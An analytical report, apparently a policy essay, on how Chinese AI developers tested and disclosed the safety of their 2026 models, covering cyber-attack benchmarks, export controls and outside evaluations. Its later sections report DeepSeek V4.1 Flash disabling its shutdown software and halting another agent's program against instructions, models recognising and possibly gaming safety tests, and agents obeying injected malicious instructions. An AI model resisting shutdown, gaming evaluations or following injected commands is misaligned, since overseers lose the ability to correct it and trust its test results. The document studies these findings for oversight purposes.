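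| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | Attack-development tasks completed | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | Attack-development tasks completed | 39 | 130 | 247 |

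GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. Z.ai used these results to promote the model, but they still measure dangerous capabilities, and they were public two weeks before the weights were.

The delay also gave open-source projects some time to fix flaws. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 in 269 projects. On 18 August, Z.ai's public register listed 53 as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. One security firm, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the findings, so noze treats the total as a measure of a disclosure program more than of the model. From 28 August, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for flaws the projects hadn't yet fixed.

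Those repairs have since become harder to follow. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Z.ai took the register off its website and now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

Z.ai described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and users can remove them with further training. Z.ai also plans to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but people who download the weights can get around that restriction too. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people use or modify the model once the weights are public.

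The GLM-5.3 license adds little protection. It requires a security review only from organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Smaller hosting companies need no review, and a criminal group would ignore the license.

It is hard to tell how much the two weeks of testing mattered to the decision. Z.ai announced the approximate release date before finishing the tests. When it published the weights, it said it had spent the time on a comprehensive safety evaluation, but IT之家's report includes no findings from it. Z.ai may have found and fixed problems, or the evaluation may have been a formality.

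By its own account, Z.ai kept its AIIA promises to test before release and to take "appropriate" measures for open models. But under the Seoul Commitments, which it also signed, Z.ai should have explained in advance what level of cyber risk would be intolerable, so that outsiders could judge whether GLM-5.3 came close. The model is very likely capable enough to count as "frontier AI", since Z.ai's published figures put it level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of ability.

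### What Moonshot's two scores show

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before anyone could download it. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company noticed during development that cyber-related text and vulnerability-research tasks had got into mid-training, when the model learns from selected text, and reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the material from both stages but kept the model's general coding skills.

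The finished model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, which involves finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express. If these scores are the share of tasks completed, the finished model failed twice as many tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%.

Moonshot compared two versions of the same model, so most of the difference in their scores probably comes from the removed data. A change in score between two successive models could have many causes, because they differ in size, data and training methods. The measures had a limited effect, since K3.1 Pro is still a better hacking tool than its predecessor, Kimi K3, though a weaker one than Moonshot could have made. That matters because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by CAISI and its British counterpart.

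The two scores don't measure what an attacker could do by retraining the downloaded model, and retraining might recover much of the 9.5-point difference. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method can eliminate the risk.

The scores also don't show whether 81.0% is safe. Moonshot's benchmark is internal, so readers can't compare the result with GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym, and Moonshot didn't say what score would have stopped the release. The scores cover only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control. They also don't show how much the filtering hurt defenders, although Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect and secure their own software.

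Moonshot stated a general aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model that only equals the best existing one doesn't extend the frontier, so if the frontier includes Mythos 5, Moonshot could let everyone download a model just as good at hacking and still meet its aim. DeepSeek's policy is stricter here because its highest risk level starts when a model matches the leading controlled-access models.

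Of the four companies, Moonshot published the best evidence of what a safety measure had achieved, although it had signed neither the AIIA nor the Seoul Commitments. About six months earlier, its technicians had told foreign visitors that AI safety research was "overrated".

### Tencent's findings and Alibaba's missing report

Tencent also restricted Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, and excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.

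Tencent described its test results in words. Its security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software or get around security protections, and its tests found that the model couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. These statements cover more kinds of risk than Moonshot's scores but are harder to assess, because Sunil and Baptista's account doesn't include a baseline for "higher". The biological finding might narrowly count as a safety result under SemiAnalysis's rule.

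Tencent promised to publish a report on its safety tests when it releases the weights. That timing is reasonable as long as the report comes out no later than the weights.

The findings at launch did not cover loss of control, although agents Tencent was using to test other companies' models had recently browsed the web in unintended ways. Tencent disclosed this in October. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models weren't responsible and promised stronger controls on agents' internet access.

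By its own account, Tencent kept its AIIA promise to test before release. Its public statement also partly fulfils the promise to tell people about potential risks.

Alibaba disclosed less about its tests. It filtered some of Qwen4-Max's training data to remove offensive cyber abilities and added protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. These disclosures describe safety measures rather than results. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) found that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card.

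Without such a document, outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba kept its AIIA promise to test Qwen4-Max before release. The company's statements about safeguards might meet part of the disclosure promise, but they don't show whether the safeguards work.

### ByteDance's new departments

ByteDance reorganized twice in the same period. In August it created a top-level department for AI data and safety, led by former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei. Despite the name, most of the work TechNode lists is about data, including finding, generating and cleaning it and checking its quality. The department grew out of a data team from 2023.

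The October change is more relevant to severe risks. Seed, ByteDance's model-building unit, set up a separate department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its work includes safety evaluation, risk monitoring, agent behavior, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Chinese media called Seed the first frontier lab in the country to have a separate department for this work. Other Chinese labs have mostly left it to company-wide security and compliance teams.

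The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed also began recruiting ten researchers and promised the department computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. The department's head reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who leads Seed. That should help safety staff get early access to models, but it also means that to delay a model, they have to persuade the person in charge of building it.

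ByteDance promised in the AIIA Commitments to have a specialist safety team, and the new department is good evidence that it has one. It may have met that promise before the department was created, since the department absorbed an existing Responsible AI team. ByteDance has improved its ability to test its models, but reports on the two changes include no test results for any Doubao model.

### What the draft export controls would do

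On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026). Exporting technology that uses AI to find software flaws would require a license.

The draft would also require a license to export the weights of the most powerful models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under this rule if it has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion class, so both would exceed the size threshold.

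But the commerce ministry says that open-source releases would get automatic licenses, which would let a company export almost as soon as it had reported. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, points out that no procedure for automatic licenses on technology exports exists yet, and that the ministry could later use such a procedure to delay or block a release. The controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app.

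Restricted technology would qualify for automatic licenses, while banned technology couldn't leave China. A developer that wants to keep publishing weights would therefore have a strong reason to remove abilities that might bring its model under the ban. It would need no license for the model if it kept the weights in China and sold access online.

### Commitment, law or business

Safety commitments alone can't explain why releases changed so much in the second half of 2026. Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba had signed the AIIA pledge in December 2024, and it doesn't require them to delay releasing weights, weaken a model or keep it closed.

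| Company | Safety result at launch | Risks covered by the result | Relation to signed commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes, benchmark scores | Cyberattacks | Consistent with the AIIA promise to test, but no known Seoul threshold for the release |
| Moonshot | Yes, scores with and without the measures | Cyberattacks | Signed neither pledge |
| Tencent | Findings in words, with a report promised later | Cyberattacks and biological risks | Consistent with the AIIA promise to test, and partly meets the one to disclose |
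| Alibaba | None found | None | AIIA promise to test can't be checked |

The timing fits better if the companies were anticipating a law. Ding and Anderson describe the companies' steps as following the government's draft, but Z.ai announced its delay two months before the draft came out. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft. It almost certainly couldn't have filtered the data, trained such a large model and compared two versions in that time, so it must have decided to remove the data earlier.

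The companies could have been reacting to earlier signals. In July the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Z.ai announced its delay about five weeks later. CNAS does not list Moonshot or Tencent among the companies called in, but they could have read about the meeting in the news.

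Tencent's choices closely match the later draft. It kept the training on finding flaws, which the draft would restrict, and dropped the training on building hacking tools, which is close to what the draft would ban. This may be a coincidence, because anyone trying to separate defense from attack would probably make similar choices.

The draft rules would exempt technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk notes that companies had an incentive to release powerful models before the rules became final. A company that cared only about the law might have published its strongest weights quickly and left the hacking ability in. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials had not considered those models an unacceptable risk. Moonshot's filtering is therefore better evidence of caution than its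 date suggests, though the caution may have been partly about what officials would accept next.

Commercial interest best explains why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba sells access to the model through its own platforms, and publishing the weights would let rival cloud companies sell access too. It also kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, more than a year before the draft controls (The Decoder, *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*). But Colville's newsletter, AI Under Heaven, reports that Alibaba kept Qwen3.7 closed and then opened Qwen3.8 in July 2026.

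An interest in closed models explains much less about Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent. Z.ai published its weights after two weeks, and the other two said they would publish theirs. All three may have had other business reasons to be careful. Colville writes in *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle* that Moonshot was raising money for a possible stock market listing in Hong Kong. A company about to sell shares would want to avoid the kind of publicity that came in October, when researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

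Alibaba's next releases should help show why it held back the flagship. It has promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models, which rivals will be able to host and attackers to retrain. If Alibaba withheld the flagship's weights mainly to prevent misuse, it has the same reason to test the smaller models for dangerous abilities and publish the results before releasing them.

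## What outside tests of Chinese models found

Outside testers have found that some Chinese models can carry out parts of a serious cyberattack and that many have weak safeguards. These results help people decide how far to trust a model. They are much less useful for judging whether its developer kept its promises, because tests of a released model's behavior don't show what the company did before releasing it.

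Suppose an invented company, Northlake, has a set of 400 biology questions, and an outside tester puts them to the company's released model and gets useful answers to only two. The tester learns that the model is fairly safe, but not whether Northlake tested and retrained it or was just lucky with its training data. If Northlake had promised to publish its own test results, it would still have to do so.

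A poor result is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show that the lab failed to test its model. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, reported on three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, an update of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek had tested R1 itself, though perhaps only after releasing it, and its researchers published their own unflattering results in *Nature* the same month.

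Most of the public evidence comes from Concordia AI, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, Fangcun AI, CAISI and Neo Research, a lab in Singapore that evaluates AI safety.

| Tester | When | Chinese models tested | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | Since late 2025 | Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent and others | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control |
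| CAICT | July 2025 | 15 open coding models | Faulty code, help with malware |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 2025 and early 2026 | Recent leading models | Seven risk areas, later five |
| CAISI | Since September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V4 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking and K3, GLM-5.2 | General ability, hacking, safeguards, political content |
| Neo Research | Published June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen3.6-Max | Whether models recognize tests, safeguards |
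| Fangcun AI | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Exceeding instructions, evading oversight, manipulation |

### Hacking ability and the lag behind American models

CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The main exercise in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

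The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so most well-run companies would be harder targets. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, K3 never produced an attack that took full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

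The institutes published their test of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after Moonshot put the model online and four days before the planned release of its weights. Very few of the releases in the SemiAnalysis review had a safety result of any kind that early.

K3's one success went further than researchers had seen some months earlier. In late 2025, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had tested seven leading models on more realistic hacking tasks. The models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on networks with several machines, and none got past real defenses. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in practice. K3's result doesn't contradict the finding about defenses, because the simulated network in its test had none.

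CAISI (2026) also tried to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones overall. It used a method from school testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Under this method, a system with ability θ has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) of solving a task of difficulty δ, which is an even chance when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

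On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

A model's overall rank is a poor predictor of how strong it is in any one dangerous ability. A Seoul signatory such as Z.ai could still cite a lag like this to argue that one of its models isn't "frontier AI".

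Testers disagree about how far behind Chinese models are at hacking. Neo Research put the cyber ability of DeepSeek's V4 Pro only three to six months behind that of Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. But on its own hacking benchmark, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

GLM-5.3 seems to have come closer to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers gave it 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, and it took full control of a program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Willison, an independent software developer, quotes them as saying that earlier models, including GLM-5.2, had never succeeded. The difference is small for a test of this size, so it's weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and the benchmark isn't public, but the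 finding doesn't reflect badly on Z.ai's engineers.

### Weak safeguards

CAICT, the think tank that drafted the AIIA Commitments, tested 15 open coding models in July 2025. ChinAI reports that nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Z.ai's GLM models and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

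Non-experts got working attack code from the models in about a third of their attempts, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT warned that such models could enable large, automated cyberattacks.

CAICT left out the names of most models, but its totals show that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were rated medium or high risk. Eleven of the 15 models received one of those two ratings, and only six of the 15 came from Z.ai and DeepSeek. The totals don't establish a similar minimum for Z.ai or DeepSeek.

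All three companies had promised in December 2024 to red-team their models before release. CAICT's ratings don't show that any of them broke that promise, and some of the 15 models may be older than the pledge. Under the transparency commitment, the companies also promised to tell the public about potential risks, so the ratings raise the question of whether any of them knew its coding model readily writes malware and didn't disclose it.

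Other testers also found weak safeguards, though not in every model. CAISI reported in 2025 that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Neo Research found that an old, well-known jailbreak worked on V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6.

CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models have varied widely in scope. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 covers safeguards and agent security. Its published evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the next model it examined after DeepSeek, covered capability and censorship, and its evaluation of V4 Pro covered capability and cost. The lack of a bad safeguard result for Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro is therefore no evidence that their safeguards were good.

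### Combining ability and safety in one index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 with scores for models from 15 developers worldwide. It tries to account for both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, because a weak model is not very dangerous even if it never refuses a request, while a very capable one needs strong safeguards. Concordia's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

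Concordia AI scores models on cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The Capability Score measures how well a model does on tasks such as exploiting software flaws or correcting laboratory procedures. The Safety Score measures how it behaves, including how often it refuses harmful requests and how honest it is. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Concordia AI combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

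The table shows how such an index behaves, using invented models and a simple illustrative formula: capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100.

| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| Wren | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Wren with reasoning | 80 | 50 | 40 |

Finch is more capable than Wren but much less risky because it refuses more. Adding reasoning to Wren raises its risk by a third, even though its safeguards are as good as before. Concordia AI found this pattern in real models. Those that reason before answering were far more capable than the others but about as safe.

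A rising index is therefore not evidence that a developer has become careless. A developer can also lower its index without improving its model's refusals, as Moonshot may have done when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

In the platform's first report, the highest Risk Index for any model, Chinese or foreign, rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, the indices for cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical risks rose early and then fell. The biological index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

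The decline for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax is encouraging, and it came while their developers published almost nothing about severe risks. The developers may have tested for dangerous capabilities and fixed what they found, or ordinary safety training may have improved refusals in general. Hunyuan's rise makes it more important for Tencent to publish its promised report on Hy4, because at launch Tencent gave only a verbal assurance about biology.

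Safeguards against biological misuse were poor across the industry. On one benchmark, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of harmful biological requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On another, 40% of the models refused more than 80%, so a developer could look much better or worse depending on which result it published. No Chinese model family scored consistently well at resisting attempts to get around safeguards, and only the GPT and Claude families did.

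By the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference. In August, AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase could come from changes to the platform, so it shouldn't be compared with the percentages from 2025 unless Concordia AI rescored the older models the same way.

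Shanghai AI Lab uses thresholds instead of an index. In the framework it developed with Concordia AI, a yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks an intolerable risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line routinely, with monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should halt development, release or both.

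The lab's first test report, in 2025, covered seven areas. These included self-replication and fraud by groups of agents, according to AI45Lab, the lab's site for this work. None of the recent leading models crossed a red line, but some crossed a yellow line. A 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas and adds ways to reduce the risks.

Z.ai signed the Seoul Commitments at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. All three Chinese companies thereby promised to set thresholds of this kind for themselves, and they could adopt or adapt the lab's. The yellow zone would be awkward for them, however, because a developer can't control the release of weights that anyone can download.

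### Oversight, and models that recognize a test

Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. In the week after DeepSeek's 17 October update, V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

The updated DeepSeek model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones that involved blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But it disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was coming, and in 2% when told to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. During another long task, it stopped a different agent's program despite instructions to leave it alone.

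The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that customers could remove most of this risk with one clear instruction. DeepSeek could tell them so in a model card, which would be an easy way to meet its AIIA promise to inform the public of risks.

Fangcun AI ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, starting 13 days before the updated version came out. The early tests were presumably of older versions, for comparison. Fangcun AI cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, which makes the results a less certain guide to normal use.

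Neo Research had measured this tendency some months earlier. Its founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, used a test Anthropic had developed, in which a model faces a fictional threat to its goals or continued operation. They scored how much awareness of being tested each model showed.

| Model | Test-recognition score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% |
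| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

The Next Web describes these scores as the share of cases in which a model both recognized the test and changed its response. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, describes only recognition and says gaming the test could follow. The difference matters because a model can notice that a scenario is made up and behave no differently. It could also behave worse if it treats the scenario as a game with no consequences.

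Clement Neo told Chow that developers' own tests might therefore not reflect how a model behaves once people use it. If so, even a developer that kept every promise to test and publish could unintentionally mislead its customers. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, so this problem applies at least as much to American system cards.

Models' ability to recognize tests also makes trends harder to interpret. According to Neo Research, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so at near American levels within a few months. A newer model that behaves better than its predecessor may be safer, or it may be better at noticing that it is being tested. That doubt applies to part of the improvement Fangcun AI saw, though it probably matters less for simple refusals than for elaborate scenarios about shutdown or blackmail.

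### Checking the developers' own figures

Outside tests are most useful for checking the accuracy of a company's published results. In the few direct comparisons available, the Chinese developers' figures were fairly accurate. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The American and British institutes ran the same benchmark and got 24%. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score for V4 Pro on a set of difficult science questions.

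DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks was a bigger problem than the accuracy of its scores. On the benchmarks it reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's wider set, which DeepSeek hadn't chosen, it looked comparable to one released eight months earlier.

Those comparisons cover tests of ability, on which companies want high scores. Nobody seems to have checked a Chinese developer's published refusal rates or biological test results in the same way, partly because there are so few to check. A developer could also choose the safety benchmarks that favor its model, and Concordia AI's two very different sets of biology results show how much that choice could affect the scores.

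### What the testers had to gain

CAISI is part of the government of the United States, China's main rival in AI. A White House plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced its first DeepSeek report by saying that it compared American and "adversary" AI and proved American dominance. CAISI's choice of tests and its summaries of them therefore deserve close scrutiny. The scores are less suspect, since outsiders can download the models and rerun the public benchmarks. CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese developers, including that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

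A tester's nationality matters most when the test covers political content. CAISI treats agreement with Communist Party positions as a fault. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of such positions when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAICT has observed that Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws and values. The same answer about Taiwan could therefore lower a model's score in a US test and raise it in a Chinese one. Most of this difficulty disappears in tests of hacking or biology because both governments regard a working attack as a bad outcome.

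Fangcun AI tested the service that customers use, through the public API and without funding from DeepSeek, so DeepSeek had no obvious way to influence the findings. But Fangcun AI couldn't see DeepSeek's internal test records, and results from the hosted service may not hold for weights that someone has downloaded and altered.

Fangcun AI, a third-party tester, also has an interest of its own. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that a faster-growing industry needs more third-party testers. Li also said that the assessment didn't mean DeepSeek had problems other developers lack. That is plausible, but a Chinese company also has reason to be tactful when discussing a national champion with a state newspaper.

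Concordia AI scores DeepSeek on its platform and has also earned a fee from the company for a separate assessment of V4-Pro. The platform predates that assessment and covers 14 other developers, which makes favoritism easier to spot, but Concordia AI should mention the fee wherever it ranks DeepSeek.

CAICT has the closest ties to the companies. It runs its safety benchmark with the AIIA, the alliance behind the December 2024 pledge, and depends on companies' willingness to take part. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that four people from CAICT, the alliance and two ministries wrote a related CAICT report. CAICT also tested R1 jointly with Ant Group, which had signed the pledge alongside DeepSeek. Leaving out companies' names spares the signatories embarrassment.

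Even so, CAICT published the finding that 11 of 15 models from three signatories carried medium or high risk, which it would have withheld if it only wanted to protect the signatories. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found in 2025 that CAICT was releasing results every quarter, while two other Chinese safety benchmarks had not been updated since January 2024 or earlier.

CAICT's closeness to the companies could be an advantage, because CAICT can ask signatories for internal records that Fangcun AI and CAISI will never see. If it named the two high-risk coding models, customers could ask the developers what their own pre-release tests found.

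## Whether unpublished results mean that tests were not done

A missing result is weak evidence that a company skipped a safety test. Chinese developers publish so few results that those who test and those who don't look much the same from outside. People who infer more than this usually rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The company promised to test its models.
2. A company that had tested would have published the results.
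3. The company published nothing.

Some people conclude from a lack of published results that a company probably didn't run safety tests. Shakeel Hashim came close to this argument in Transformer when he criticized the lack of safety results for DeepSeek's V3.2.

If a promise to test has any effect, it makes testing more likely, so the first premise counts slightly against the conclusion. The premise matters mainly because it means that a lab that didn't test broke its promise. Anyone can check the third premise by searching, though the search may miss a document. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

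### The inference in numbers

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 companies tested their latest model. The other 50 publish no results, assuming none make them up. If 40 of the companies that tested also publish no results, then 50 of the 90 companies without published results, or about 56%, didn't test. If only 10 of the companies that tested publish no results, the share is 50 of 60, or about 83%.

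If p is the share of companies that tested and s is the share of testing companies that stay silent, the chance that a silent company didn't test is (1 − p) / (1 − p + ps). The table applies this formula to other invented values of p and s.

| Share of companies that tested | Chance a silent company didn't test, if 80% of testers stay silent | The same, if 20% of testers stay silent |
|---|---|---|
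| 80% | 24% | 56% |
| 50% | 56% | 83% |
| 20% | 83% | 95% |

In judging whether a company ran a test, how common that kind of test is matters as much as the lack of published results. A company must pass content tests to complete its filing, so the share of public Chinese chatbots that have had them must be high. No Chinese rule requires testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, so the share tested for that could be low. A reader who finds no results of either kind can reasonably conclude that the company tested for political content and probably didn't test for help with biological weapons.

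SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of 857 releases, so the number of releases tested depends on how often developers left results unpublished. If they published nothing for 20% of the releases they tested, they tested about 39, or less than 5% of all releases. If they published nothing for 80%, they tested about 155, or 18%. To have tested half of all releases, they must have published nothing for about 93% of those they tested. In that case, the absence of published results would raise the probability that a release was untested only from 50% to 52%.

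Anyone who accepts the second premise must therefore accept that Chinese developers ran almost no tests. That is very hard to believe about safety tests as a whole, given the filing requirements. It is quite possible for dangerous-capability tests, but that conclusion comes mostly from the low starting share.

### Whether companies that test also publish

There is a reasonable case that developers who had run safety tests would publish the results. Publishing takes little effort once staff have run the test, and a good result helps to promote the model. Chinese developers readily publish their mathematics and coding scores. If customers assumed the worst about companies that published no safety results, even a mediocre result would be worth publishing, and only companies with terrible results or none would publish nothing.

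But customers don't seem to assume the worst. R1 became world-famous about eight months before DeepSeek's fuller safety results appeared in *Nature*. Someone who applied the three-premise argument during those months would have been right that DeepSeek had published very little, but might have been wrong about its testing. The same applies to at least 16 of SemiAnalysis's 31 results, which came out after launch, although staff may also have run some of those tests late.

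Other results have stayed inside companies. Chang and Hsiao describe one such case, based on unnamed sources, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. A case involving Z.ai is better documented. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Z.ai said that it ran its final safety evaluations on the same version of its flagship model that it released. The institute found no details of those evaluations for GLM-5. If Z.ai's answer is true, it tested the model but did not publish the results.

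Z.ai told the institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but hadn't published it because the field was changing fast and the solutions were uncertain. A company could withhold results from a new and unreliable biology test for similar reasons.

Even companies that publish long system cards leave some results unpublished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, citing some of the government testing by CAISI and its British counterpart.

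DeepSeek can do something essential to its business and publish nothing about it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company no points for disclosing its main public sources of training data, because DeepSeek had provided no information about acquiring data, though it obviously had acquired some. This doesn't show that DeepSeek also had unpublished safety tests, since companies have special reasons to be quiet about data, such as copyright claims.

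These cases don't show what share of developers that run tests leave the results unpublished, because outsiders hear about an unpublished test only when someone leaks it or a company mentions it. Still, for Chinese developers before late 2026, the share was probably closer to 80% than to 20%. This may be changing. Now that DeepSeek has promised to publish results, its failure to publish any for a future model would be much stronger evidence that something was wrong.

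### Six explanations for the silence

People have suggested several reasons why Chinese developers publish so little, including that they ran tests but withheld the results, or that they ran few tests.

| Explanation | What it suggests about tests for severe risks | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| No law requires publication | Nothing either way | Companies publish soon after a law requires it |
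| The results went to the regulator during filing | Tests done, if the files cover more than content | Filing documents contain results on weapons or cyberattacks |
| Safety teams are small and releases frequent | Fewer tests | Results are rarest for models released in quick succession, and become more common as teams grow |
| Bad results are politically or commercially sensitive | Tests done and withheld | Leaked results are worse than published ones |
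| Chinese models trail the frontier | Fewer tests | A company starts publishing on a risk when its model catches up in that area |
| Open weights let others test | Fewer tests, left to outsiders | Closed models come with results more often than open ones |

Mistral, a French developer that also releases open weights, helps narrow down these explanations. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of Mistral testing its flagship model for biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, automated AI research or scheming, and the same was true of DeepSeek's V4. Mistral doesn't have to file its models with Beijing or worry about embarrassing the Chinese government. One company is a weak comparison, but its example suggests that a developer may publish no test results even without reasons specific to China.

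#### Law and filing

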